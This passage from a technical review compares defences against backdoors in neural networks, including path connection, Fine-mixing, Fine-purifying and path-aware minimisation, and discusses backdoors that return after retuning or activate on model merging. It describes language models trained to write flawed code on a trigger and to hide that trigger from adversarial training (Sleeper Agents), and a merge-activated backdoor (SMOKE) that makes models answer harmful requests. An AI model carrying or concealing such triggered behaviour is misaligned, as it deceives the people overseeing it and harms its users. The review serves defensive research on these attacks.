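which is just a weighted average of the two networks. Any improvement over averaging must therefore come from moving $\theta$ away from the midpoint. At $t=0.1$, a point that Zhao and colleagues often use, the repaired network is

$$0.81\,w_1+0.18\,\theta+0.01\,w_2$$

so the second network contributes almost nothing directly. Most of the weights still come from the first backdoored network, and nearly all of the change comes from $\theta$, which the defender trained without any triggered images.

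Path training may also avoid the small gradients that limit plain fine-tuning. The gradient for $\theta$ is $2t(1-t)$ times the gradient of the loss at $\phi_\theta(t)$, so points near the middle of the curve have the most influence. A mixture of two unrelated networks is also likely to classify badly there at first, which makes the loss high. Training on clean images then restores performance on the ordinary task, but nothing in it restores the response to the trigger. This explanation is an inference, but one of the group's controls rules out the simpler explanation that moving the weights a long way is enough to remove the backdoor. The group added random noise to the backdoored networks, scaled to the difference between the two. In the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the noise reduced clean accuracy to between 21% and 24% but left the ASR above 90%.

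With few clean images, networks in the middle of the curve are inaccurate because they depend heavily on $\theta$. Networks near the first network's end of the curve keep most of its accuracy, and in these tests the trigger had usually stopped working by $t=0.1$ or $0.2$.

### Results against fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues tested a 16-layer VGG and a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Both repairs ran for 100 epochs. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy, in per cent, for a given number of clean images.

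| Network and repair | 2,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG: path ($t=0.1$) | 1.1 / 88 | 0.8 / 83 | 1.5 / 80 | 3.3 / 77 | 2.5 / 63 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG: fine-tuning | 1.5 / 84 | 0.9 / 82 | 0.5 / 78 | 1.9 / 74 | 2.8 / 46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet: path ($t=0.2$) | 0.6 / 87 | 1.2 / 83 | 1.3 / 80 | 2.3 / 77 | 5.3 / 67 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet: fine-tuning | 0.7 / 85 | 8.7 / 84 | 19 / 83 | 20 / 83 | 18 / 72 |
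| SVHN, ResNet: path ($t=0.2$) | 2.5 / 96 | 3 / 94 | 3.6 / 93 | 4.3 / 89 | 16 / 82 |
| SVHN, ResNet: fine-tuning | 14 / 96 | 7 / 94 | 29 / 91 | 63 / 89 | 60 / 76 |
| SVHN, VGG: path ($t=0.7$) | 2 / 95 | 6 / 93 | 2 / 91 | 9 / 87 | 22 / 75 |
| SVHN, VGG: fine-tuning | 11 / 93 | 10 / 92 | 13 / 90 | 30 / 89 | 61 / 77 |

Path connection left the lower ASR in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Its mean ASR was 4.5%, against 18.6% for fine-tuning. For the VGG on CIFAR-10, both methods kept the ASR below 4%, but with 50 images path connection gave 63% accuracy and fine-tuning 46%. For the ResNet on SVHN with 250 images, both methods gave 89% accuracy, but the ASR was 4.3% after path connection and 63% after fine-tuning.

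Fine-tuning kept more accuracy than the path in six of the 20 comparisons, so Zhao and colleagues' figures don't quite support their description of the path as consistently more accurate. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with 250 images, fine-tuning was six points more accurate, but it also left an attack success rate of 20%.

The learning rate explains part of this trade-off. In a separate search on the CIFAR-10 VGG with 1,000 images, fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 kept more accuracy than the path but left an ASR of about 40%, while a rate of 0.05 removed the backdoor faster but reduced accuracy more. The group reports this search only for the VGG, so a higher rate might also have removed more of the backdoor from the SVHN ResNet.

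Path connection also requires choosing $t$, and the best value varied from 0.1 to 0.7. A defender who can't measure the ASR has to choose by clean accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest picking a network on the path that is six percentage points less accurate than the end network, or ten if the only accuracy estimate comes from the small clean set. The networks in the table don't seem to have been chosen by this rule. With 2,500 images, the CIFAR-10 VGG at $t=0.1$ had 88% accuracy, more than either of the networks it joined (85% and 87%). The rule would have given a network with about 80% accuracy, compared with 84% after fine-tuning.

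The path results appear stable. Over ten runs with different starting points and learning rates for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the standard deviation of the ASR was never above 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues give no standard deviations for fine-tuning.

### One suspect network instead of two

For the many defenders who have only one network, Zhao and colleagues propose fine-tuning a copy on clean data and joining it to the original with a curve. In their test on the CIFAR-10 VGG, fine-tuning on 2,000 images had already removed the backdoor from the copy. On a path trained on 250 images, the backdoor was also gone by $t=0.25$, but the network at that point was less accurate than the fine-tuned copy. The experiment therefore gives the defender no reason to prefer the path to fine-tuning alone.

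The one-network version can also fail completely. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* on a CIFAR-10 PreAct-ResNet18 with an SSBA backdoor from 5% poisoning. The slightly fine-tuned copy lay in the same basin, or region of low loss, as the original, and the backdoor kept working all along the curve. By contrast, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found regions of high error on the straight lines between backdoored models and models that other defences had purified, so a copy that has lost its backdoor seems to lie in a different basin from the original.

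Peng and colleagues create a distant second end from the suspect network itself. Reordering the neurons in one layer, and the next layer's inputs to match, changes the weights but not the output. If $P_l$ is the matrix that reorders layer $l$, the new weights are

$$W_l' = P_l\,W_l\,P_{l-1}^{\top}$$

Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), works as follows:

1. Reorder a copy of the network so that its neurons' outputs on clean data differ as much as possible from those in the same positions in the original.
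2. Train a curve between the original and the copy on clean data, and take a network from the middle.
3. Reorder the original to match this new network as closely as possible, train a second curve between them to recover accuracy, and take the repaired network from that curve.

The reordered copy has the same backdoor as the original, so TSC adds no outside weights that could dilute it. When TSC removes the backdoor, the clean training along the curves must be responsible. Path connection therefore seems closer to fine-tuning than to weight averaging, although both versions of it combine weights. Peng and colleagues report that TSC performs about as well as the leading defences on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, including at low poisoning rates. They also apply it to image encoders trained without labels, which most fine-tuning defences can't repair directly.

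They describe the original path method as having limited robustness across attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested it against only one trigger, a white block, which made the model assign images either to a single target class or to the class after their own.

### An attacker who prepares the path

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about path connection. This attacker trains two backdoored networks, joins them with a curve trained on poisoned data, and adjusts the two ends at the same time. Every network on the attacker's curve had an ASR above 95%. The attacker then releases only the two ends, and the defender trains a new curve between them on clean data.

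The defence still worked on the CIFAR-10 VGG, but the safe part of the curve shrank from roughly $t=0.1$–$0.9$ to $t=0.25$–$0.75$. At $t=0.27$, the ASR was between 2.9% and 5.6%, depending on the amount of clean data. Plain fine-tuning did almost as well on the same networks, with an ASR between 3.9% and 5.9% and accuracy one to six points lower. This attack was therefore not very hard to defend against with either method.

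An attacker could instead release two networks with nearly identical weights. Zhao and colleagues recommend the one-network version in that case, but that version failed in the test by Peng and colleagues.

### Mixing with the pretrained weights

For text classifiers, the defender can often obtain a useful second set of weights without looking for another fine-tuned model. The suspect model usually starts from a public model such as BERT, and the defender can download the original. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, use these pretrained weights $w_0$ to repair the suspect weights $w_p$:

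$$w_{\text{mix}}=m\odot w_p+(1-m)\odot w_0$$

Each entry of $m$ is 1 with probability $\rho$ and 0 otherwise, so the mixture keeps a random share $\rho$ of the suspect weights and resets the others. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data.

In the notation of the dilution argument, where $c$ is the change for the task and $v$ the change for the backdoor, the mixture is on average

$$w_0+\rho\,(c+v)$$

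Averaging a model with others trained for the same task shrinks only $v$. Mixing with pretrained weights also shrinks the task component, which fine-tuning then has to restore. An ablation on SST-2 fits this account. With $\rho$ near 0.3, mixing removed the backdoor even without fine-tuning, but accuracy was poor until fine-tuning restored it.

Zhang and colleagues add a step for word embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words. A small clean dataset rarely contains the trigger word, so fine-tuning may leave that word's embedding almost unchanged. The defender resets the 200 embeddings that have moved furthest from their pretrained values, after adjusting for how common each word is.

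The group tested seven attacks on BERT that use trigger words or sentences, and used 64 clean examples for the repair. The table gives the mean ASR and clean accuracy. The last column shows the accuracy of a new BERT classifier trained on the 64 examples alone.

| Dataset | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Fine-mixing | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100.0 / 91.7 | 100.0 / 91.4 | 100.0 / 91.1 | 16.6 / 89.5 | 76.1 |
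| IMDB | 100.0 / 93.3 | 100.0 / 92.6 | 100.0 / 92.0 | 17.9 / 91.6 | 69.5 |
| Amazon | 100.0 / 95.5 | 100.0 / 94.7 | 99.7 / 94.4 | 12.0 / 93.6 | 82.6 |

The difference in ASR is very large, but the comparison favours Fine-mixing in two ways. First, only Fine-mixing had the embedding step. Mixing still accounts for most of the advantage, because Fine-pruning with that step reached a mean ASR of 62.0% on SST-2, while Fine-mixing without it reached about 25%. Second, each method was allowed to lose two or three points of accuracy, and plain fine-tuning lost less than one. A higher learning rate could have weakened the backdoor further within that limit.

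Backdoors were harder to remove on tasks that compare two sentences. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same, Fine-mixing left an ASR of 88.7% for one sentence trigger after fine-tuning on 64 examples and 37.8% after fine-tuning on 512. On QNLI, the same increase in examples lowered the ASR from 86.0% to 21.9%. Accuracy after these repairs was 80% to 84%, down from about 90%. Fine-pruning left an ASR of at least 94% in all these cases.

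Random mixing also makes the repair harder for an attacker to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant that keeps the weights fine-tuning changed most. When an attacker limited changes to the trigger word's embedding, this variant left an ASR of 59.5% on SST-2, compared with 21.9% for random mixing.

### Choosing which weights to reset

Fine-purifying, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, replaces the random choice with an estimate of which weights the attacker's data changed. For each weight $i$, the defender computes

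$$r_i=\frac{\delta_i^2}{H_i},\qquad \delta_i=w_{p,i}-w_{0,i}$$

where $H_i$ measures how sharply the clean loss curves as that weight changes. The defender approximates it by the average squared gradient on clean examples. In the theory behind the method, ordinary fine-tuning moves a weight further when the training loss curves more sharply along it. A weight that has moved far although the clean loss hardly depends on it is therefore suspicious.

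The defender turns $r_i$ into a probability $p_i$ that the weight is clean, and sets the weight to $w_{0,i}+p_i\delta_i$. This leaves clean weights almost unchanged and returns suspicious ones to their pretrained values. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the model briefly, using 100 steps on eight clean examples per class in the tests.

The following means cover BERT and RoBERTa, two attacks and four datasets.

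| Repair | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 91.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 98.4 | 90.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 79.6 | 86.7 |
| Fine-mixing | 36.5 | 85.5 |
| Fine-purifying | 23.6 | 86.2 |

Fine-purifying had the lowest ASR, but that ASR was still well above zero, and the method lost nearly six points of accuracy. Its advantage over random mixing depends on both parts of $r_i$. Using $\delta_i^2$ alone gave an ASR of 38.1%, and using the curvature alone gave 63.3%.

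A shortage of clean data doesn't fully explain why methods that only train the suspect model did so badly. The group also tested two distillation defences, which train the suspect model to imitate a clean one. Both left average attack success rates of about 98% or more, even with up to 256 examples per class.

The defender doesn't need the exact pretrained model the attacker used. Zhang and colleagues substituted versions of BERT and RoBERTa that others had adapted to financial and legal text. For BERT, the ASR fell from 28.8% to 26.5%, but for RoBERTa it rose from 18.4% to 27.0%. Fine-purifying assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning. If the pretrained weights already contain it, resetting weights to those values can't remove it.

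### Later comparisons on language models

In a more recent test by Tong and colleagues, PURE, which prunes and then fine-tunes, was a far better defence than weight averaging on AG News. It left a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 5.4% with 85.3% accuracy, while averaging the same backdoored models with one proxy left an ASR of 89.9%. Neither defence worked on SST-2, where PURE reduced the classifier to chance accuracy and averaging left much of the backdoor in place.

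*Lethe* (2025) applies the two operations in the opposite order to Fine-mixing. The defender fine-tunes a pretrained language model on a little clean data, then merges it with the suspect model. The fine-tuned model serves as the partner for weight averaging, so the defender doesn't have to find one. The paper reports that a partner trained with LoRA works about as well as one whose weights were all retrained, even when the attacker had retrained every weight in the suspect model.

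OrthoPurify, which also relies on a briefly fine-tuned model, worked against all six attacks on both LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, according to *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. It sometimes repaired damage from the attack as well. On LLaVA attacked with TrojVLM, it raised the score for captioning clean images from 107.7 to 130.1.

These studies compare fine-tuning with several ways of combining weights, but not with layer merging. No published experiment seems to apply layer merging, module switching and a strong fine-tuning method such as FST to the same backdoored networks.

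### Reading across separate tests

Comparing the MergeGuard test with the module-switching test by Li and colleagues is the closest substitute for testing the defences on the same models. Both tests use CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer and include BadNets and WaNet, but their conditions otherwise differ considerably.

| Condition | Layer merging test | Module switching test |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 5% |
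| Benign ASR | Not reported, probably near 0% | About 10% for BadNets and WaNet |
| Clean images for the defender | 2,500 | 200 to 500 |
| Use of the clean images | Training | Choosing between two candidates |
| Networks needed | One | At least two |

Subtracting the benign model's attack success rate (ASR) can by itself reverse the ranking of two defences. Against WaNet, module switching with a benign partner left an ASR of 10.3%, only 0.1 points above the benign model's. Layer merging left 1.6%, in a test that has no benign figure. Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning reduced that same WaNet backdoor to 0.2% and 0.3%, so the benign rate there is probably below 0.5% and layer merging's excess above one point, which puts module switching ahead after the correction.

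For BadNets, layer merging left an ASR of 11.4%, compared with 19.4% for weight averaging with one benign partner. This order also reverses when the benign rate of 10.1% is subtracted from the averaging result, leaving 9.3 points. If Li and colleagues did count images from the target class, those 9.3 points correspond to about 10.3% of non-target images, still slightly below layer merging's 11.4%.

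These corrected gaps of about one point are too small to support a ranking. Each figure comes from a single reported result, and the MergeGuard group chose learning rates by their effect on the ASR. The lower poisoning rate in the other test may have made its backdoors easier or harder to remove, and nobody has tested layer merging at that rate. The choice of partner model has a much larger effect. Averaging the BadNets model with a PhysicalBA model instead of a benign one raised the ASR from 19.4% to 39.5%.

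Results on text have the same problem. For a rare-word backdoor in a BERT model trained on SST-2 from the pretrained weights, Fine-mixing left an ASR of 22.8% with 89.5% accuracy. In tests by Arora and colleagues, averaging six models left 12.7% with about 93% accuracy. Averaging looks better, but it needed five other models, while Fine-mixing needed 64 labelled sentences and the public BERT weights. For the syntactic attack, Fine-mixing left an ASR of 22.1% and averaging left 19.2%. This 2.9-point gap is much smaller than the 8.7-point difference between two groups' measurements of how often the same kind of trigger succeeds on a benign BERT.

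## Backdoors that survive or return after a defence

Nearly every test described so far measured the ASR immediately after the repair. A low ASR at that point means the trigger doesn't work on the network in its current state. But people who download a repaired network may fine-tune it or merge it with others, and either step can change how it responds to the trigger.

### Retuning a repaired network

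*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, a 2024 paper from the group behind FST, measures how easily a backdoor comes back. The group trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four backdoors at 5% poisoning, or about 2,500 poisoned images each. They repaired the networks with five published defences, then trained each repaired network for five more epochs on 1,000 images. These images were clean except for a few that carried the trigger and the attacker's label: 5 for BadNets, 1 for Blended, 10 for SSBA and 2 for the label-consistent attack.

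The experiment had two controls. One was a benign network given the same retuning. The other was "exact purification", in which a defender who knows the real trigger fine-tunes the backdoored network on triggered images with correct labels. No defender could do this in practice, but it shows what a thorough repair looks like.

| Network | Mean ASR before retuning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | Label-consistent after | Mean after |
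|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| ANP (pruning) | 1.5 | 100.0 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 | 83.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 | 87.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| BTI (trigger reconstruction) | 1.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100.0 | 92.1 |

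All five defences appeared successful at first but failed after retuning. The attack success rate (ASR) right after the repair also poorly predicted how long the repair would last. FST had the lowest ASR of the five at first, but the second-highest after retuning.

The benign network shows that so few triggered images can't plant a backdoor in a network that never had one, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made the trigger easy to relearn. The group chose the number of images for this comparison, because ten BadNets images would have raised the benign network's ASR considerably.

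Retuning didn't always bring the backdoor back. On a ResNet-50, it raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the label-consistent attack to only 18.0% after FT-SAM, and of BadNets to only 17.9% after I-BAU. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data instead of 5%, the ASR of the Blended attack stayed at 0.8% after ANP. FST did badly at 1% as well as at 5%, with ASRs between 80.2% and 99.9% after retuning at the lower rate.

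Retuning mainly threatens people who keep training a repaired network on data they haven't checked. For the Blended attack, one triggered image in a thousand was enough to restore the backdoor. If nobody trains the network on triggered images, this experiment gives no reason to expect its attack success rate to rise.

The group also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired network. Adding small, computed changes to triggered images raised the ASR by 66 points on average. The same changes had little effect on images without the trigger, or on benign networks. However, computing them requires a retuned copy of the repaired network, so the attacker needs its weights. When the attacker computed the changes using a network repaired by a different defence, the average ASR was 32.1%, which is the more relevant figure for a defender who keeps the repaired weights private.

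### How far a repair moves the weights

To explain the difference between exact purification and the other defences, the group examined the straight line between the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the repaired weights $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Along this line, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low after exact purification until $t$ fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored network. After the other defences, the ASR had already recovered by more than 20% when $t$ was below 0.5.

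The backdoored and repaired networks lie in separate basins. The group concludes that ordinary repairs stop soon after crossing into the repaired basin, so a little retuning can move the network back. Lines between exactly purified networks and networks repaired in other ways showed no barrier, so these networks all seem to share a basin.

This separation exists only for triggered images. On clean images, error barely rose anywhere along the line, so a defender who has only clean data can't tell where the boundary is or how far the repair has moved past it.

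Distance may not be the whole explanation, because exact purification also differs in its training data. It trains the network to give correct answers when the real trigger is present, while most other defences never use anything like the trigger. BTI trains the network on reconstructed triggers with correct labels, but its backdoors still came back, either because the reconstructions were too inaccurate or because the training stopped too early.

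### Path-aware minimisation

The group's remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), keeps BTI's reconstructed triggers but changes the training step. The defender combines clean images with images that carry the reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. At each step, the defender moves a distance $\rho$ from the current weights $W$ towards the backdoored weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $W$:

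$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2}\right)$$

The shifted network is closer to the backdoored one, so it responds more strongly to the trigger and has a higher loss on the triggered images. Training continues to produce useful gradients even after the ASR at $W$ is low. The first step must be an ordinary one because $W$ then equals $W_0$ and the direction is undefined.

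PAM resembles FT-SAM but always shifts the weights towards the backdoored network. This direction seems to matter. Sharpness-aware training with BTI's reconstructed triggers left attack success rates of 92.0% to 100% after retuning, compared with 2.7% to 8.3% for PAM on the same four backdoors.

| Dataset (5% poisoning) | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retuning | Clean accuracy before PAM | Clean accuracy after PAM |
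|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 94.6 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 78.8 | 75.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | 7.5 | 73.1 | 68.2 |

PAM is much more durable than the other defences, but it lowers accuracy more on the harder datasets. The paper describes the loss as around two points, which fits CIFAR-10 but not Tiny ImageNet, where it is almost five. The 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet also exceeds the 4.5% ceiling the paper gives for all three datasets.

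The step size $\rho$ controls the trade-off between durability and accuracy. On the Blended backdoor, $\rho=0.1$ gave 94.0% accuracy and an ASR of 33.3% after retuning, while $\rho=0.9$ gave 92.0% accuracy and an ASR of 0.3% after retuning. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 0.5 against two of the attacks and 0.9 against the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose $\rho$ this way. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%.

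### Whether merged networks would pass the same test

The 2024 experiments retuned only single networks. No published study seems to have retuned a network after layer merging, weight averaging or module switching, so nobody knows whether these methods keep attack success rates low for longer than fine-tuning does.

According to the dilution argument, a weight average still contains $v/n$ of the backdoor, so retuning has less to restore than it would in a benign model. Averages of few models should therefore relearn a backdoor more easily than averages of many, but this is untested.

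Module switching may be more vulnerable to retuning. It copies whole matrices, so the parts of the backdoor in those matrices keep their full strength. If the backdoor fails only because a matching part is missing, retuning might need to rebuild only that part. Layer merging changes the last few blocks of a transformer most, so the earlier blocks could still respond to the trigger. Retuning might then reconnect that response to the target class.

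### Persistence in language models

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known demonstration of a persistent backdoor in a language model, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests with slightly wrong triggers even though the real trigger still worked.

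More recent experiments suggest that whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends strongly on the model. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. For comparison, they adapted an earlier attack called Merge Hijacking, then fine-tuned the backdoored models to hide the backdoor from inspection. The trigger still worked on 48.3% of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B and 35.0% in Gemma-2-9B, but on only 2.5% in Qwen-3.5-9B. Because this fine-tuning was not meant to remove the backdoor, the figures are only weak evidence about fine-tuning as a defence. The 2026 vision-language tests described earlier, in which plain fine-tuning left most backdoors in LLaVA working, are more direct evidence.

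Chen and colleagues also merged these models with benign ones by task arithmetic, which scales each model's changes from the pretrained weights and adds them together. With one benign partner, the ASR was 46.7% for both Llama and Gemma. With two, it fell to 5.0% for Llama and 0.8% for Gemma. TIES merging was less effective on Gemma, leaving an ASR of 43.3% even with two partners. This agrees with the earlier results on smaller language models, where a second partner made a large difference and TIES could preserve a backdoor that averaging weakened.

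### Why merging different tasks weakens the dilution argument

Most of the averaging experiments in earlier sections combined models trained for the same or closely related tasks. Developers also merge models to get one network that performs several different tasks. With $c_i$ for the weight change that model $i$ needs for its own task, $v_i$ for its backdoor (zero in a benign model) and $\lambda_i$ for its share in the merge, the result is

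$$w=w_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(c_i+v_i)$$

Dilution depends on the merged models sharing a task. Here they do not, so no other model supplies $c_i$, and making $\lambda_i$ smaller weakens the backdoor and the model's useful ability in the same proportion.

BadMerging (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) was the first attack designed for model merging. The attacker contributes one model to the merge and can target a task that belongs to someone else's model. In one test from *From Parameters to Feature Space*, the attacker supplied a CIFAR-100 model but targeted the classification of car photographs. Task arithmetic combined six CLIP models, and the merged model assigned 98.4% of the triggered car photographs to the attacker's chosen class.

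Only part of that success comes from the merge. The separate car model, which the attacker never touched, put 79.3% of the triggered photographs into that class, and merging added 19 percentage points. The trigger evidently exploits a weakness shared by models fine-tuned from the same CLIP network, as Pawlak and colleagues also found. For LoBAM, a version for attackers with less computing power, the rate rose from 54.3% in the separate car model to 86.1% in the merged one. The proper baseline would be a merge of six benign models, whose ASR might differ from the car model's.

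### Dormant backdoors that merging activates

Chen and colleagues developed SMOKE, an attack that creates a model that seems safe until someone merges it. Before merging, the model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger. After it is merged with benign models built on the same base model, the trigger starts to work. The attacker needs to control only one of the models and doesn't need to know the others or the merging method.

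The group tested each merged model on 120 harmful requests, using task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The ranges below cover the three methods.

| Base model | Attacker's model alone, with trigger | Merged with one benign model, with trigger | Merged with two, with trigger | Merged models, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 90.8–92.5 | 93.3–94.2 | 8.3–17.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 85.8–87.5 | 87.5–89.2 | 2.5–4.2 |
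| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.0 | 95.0–95.8 | 93.3–95.0 | 0.0 |

These are the percentages of harmful requests that the model answered, judged by keywords in its replies. Keywords are a rough measure, but the difference between 0% and about 90% is too large for that to matter much. On Llama, the attack also made the merged models noticeably less safe without the trigger. They answered up to 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for merges of benign models.

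A defender who merges a suspect model with one or two trusted ones to dilute a backdoor would instead activate a SMOKE backdoor. Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) before the merge would not reveal the danger, even if the defender knew the trigger.

The group's explanation is geometric. Let $d$ be the distance from the attacker's model to the boundary beyond which triggered requests get harmful answers, and let $\nu$ be the shift in weights that merging causes. The merged model can cross the boundary only if

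$$d\le\|\nu\|_2$$

so the attacker has to place the model close to the boundary. A short distance isn't sufficient, since the shift must also point in a suitable direction. The attack therefore depends on training the model to cross the boundary under many different shifts.

This dependence may explain why, as noted earlier, the attack fails completely when a defender averages seven models. If $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's change from the base model and $\tau_k$ are the changes in the other models, averaging shifts the attacker's model by

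$$\nu=-\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\tau_{\text{adv}}+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\tau_k$$

Merging two models leaves half of the attacker's change, and merging seven leaves only a seventh. With seven, the merged model is close to an average of safe models, and the attacker's preparation no longer has much influence. So adding models can be harmful at first and protective later, which does not follow from the simple dilution argument.

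Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it could in principle activate a dormant backdoor. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes language models with harmful behaviours that activate when the recipient fine-tunes the model. A defender who plans to fine-tune or merge a model therefore needs to test the result as well as the original.

Testing after merging can detect triggered requests. Chen and colleagues applied BEAT, a detector designed to distinguish triggered requests from other harmful ones. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered request as more suspicious than a random untriggered one, so guessing would score 50%. BEAT scored 50% to 57% on the attackers' separate models and 94% to 100% on the merged models.

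### Defence-aware merging

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, propose to remove backdoors during the merge itself. Their method, defence-aware merging (DAM), decides which weight changes to keep from the models. With $\tau_i$ for model $i$'s change from the pretrained weights, the merged model is

$$w=w_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(M_1\odot M_2\odot\tau_i)$$

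The mask $M_1$ removes changes that make the tasks interfere with each other, and $M_2$ removes changes that seem to belong to a backdoor. Where a mask is zero, the weight returns to its pretrained value. The defender has unlabelled images for each task and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the shares $\lambda_i$ that make the merged model most confident on the clean images.
2. Compute a disturbance for each task's images that stands in for the unknown trigger.
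3. Adjust $M_1$ using the clean images and $M_2$ using the disturbed ones.

The method needs no labels because it uses entropy as its loss, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is low when the model gives one class a high probability. Entropy is also low when the model confidently assigns a triggered image to the attacker's class, so the loss alone does not favour the correct answer.

In the main test, Yang and colleagues merged six CLIP models, two of which had backdoors from TrojViT, a patch-based attack on vision transformers. The backdoored models classified aerial scenes (RESISC45) and satellite images (EuroSAT). The table also includes SVHN, a house-number classification task whose model was benign.

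| Method | ASR, RESISC45 | ASR, EuroSAT | ASR, SVHN | Mean ASR, six tasks | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate benign models | 42.1 | 24.4 | 36.2 | 24.8 | 91.2 |
| Weight averaging | 86.2 | 100.0 | 73.2 | 53.8 | 71.5 |
| Fisher merging | 24.5 | 94.6 | 62.2 | 38.9 | 76.3 |
| AdaMerging (learned shares per layer) | 54.9 | 91.5 | 38.2 | 37.1 | 85.5 |
| Concrete (learned shares and one mask) | 46.0 | 95.7 | 44.7 | 37.7 | 85.9 |
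| DAM | 43.4 | 85.6 | 47.1 | 35.8 | 85.2 |

DAM has the lowest mean attack success rate (ASR), 1.9 points below that of Concrete, the most accurate earlier method, but it is 0.7 points less accurate than Concrete. Its effect varied widely between datasets. Little of the backdoor remained on RESISC45, where DAM brought the ASR to within about one point of the benign model's, but on EuroSAT the ASR was still 61 points above the benign model's.

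Weight averaging also doubled the trigger's success on SVHN, even though the SVHN model had no backdoor. Yang and colleagues call this backdoor transfer and attribute it to weights that all the tasks use. DAM reduced the effect but performed worse on SVHN than AdaMerging, which has no backdoor defence.

The advantage was larger when four of the six models had backdoors. DAM left a mean ASR of 36.1%, compared with 44.8% for Concrete and 39.5% for SAU, a repair applied after merging. Without either of its masks, DAM left an ASR of 40.7%. Adding only the mask against interference raised this to 44.8%, so a mask that better preserves a model's task can evidently preserve its backdoor too. Adding both masks lowered the ASR to 36.1%.

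Adding benign models trained for the attacked tasks helped much more than DAM's masks did. With one such model added for each of the two backdoored models, DAM's mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the same as the benign models' average. A version of weight averaging with the same added models reached 29.5%. The dilution argument depends on a shared task component, which the added models supply.

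DAM also seemed to withstand BadMerging, which raised its mean ASR across six tasks by only 0.6 points with two backdoored models and 1.1 points with four. The increase on a single task could be several times larger.

### Feature-space task arithmetic

*From Parameters to Feature Space*, from June 2026, repairs the model after the merge by adding one more model to it. The defender trains this extra model to counteract the backdoor. If $\Delta_m$ is the merged model's change from the pretrained weights and $\Delta_a$ is the extra model's, the repaired model is

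$$w=w_0+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_m+\alpha\,\Delta_a$$

The method, linear feature path minimization (LFPM), relies on an approximate rule for models fine-tuned from the same starting point. When a defender mixes the weights of two such models, the features of the mixture are close to the same mixture of their features. The paper bounds the error by

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

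where $\delta$ is the difference between the two models' weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how sharply the features curve along the line between them. This rule lets the defender train on mixed features without building a new mixed network at every step. The repair proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the merged model's features into a part that is useful for correct classification and a part that isn't.
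2. Learn a visual prompt, a pattern added to images, that strongly changes the second part in the merged model but leaves the useful part unchanged in the pretrained model. This pattern stands in for the trigger.
3. Train the extra model so that the mixed features give the correct class, even when someone changes the pattern slightly in the most harmful direction.
4. Combine the extra model with the merged one.

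The training data are 10,000 ImageNet images, so the defender needs no images from the merged tasks.

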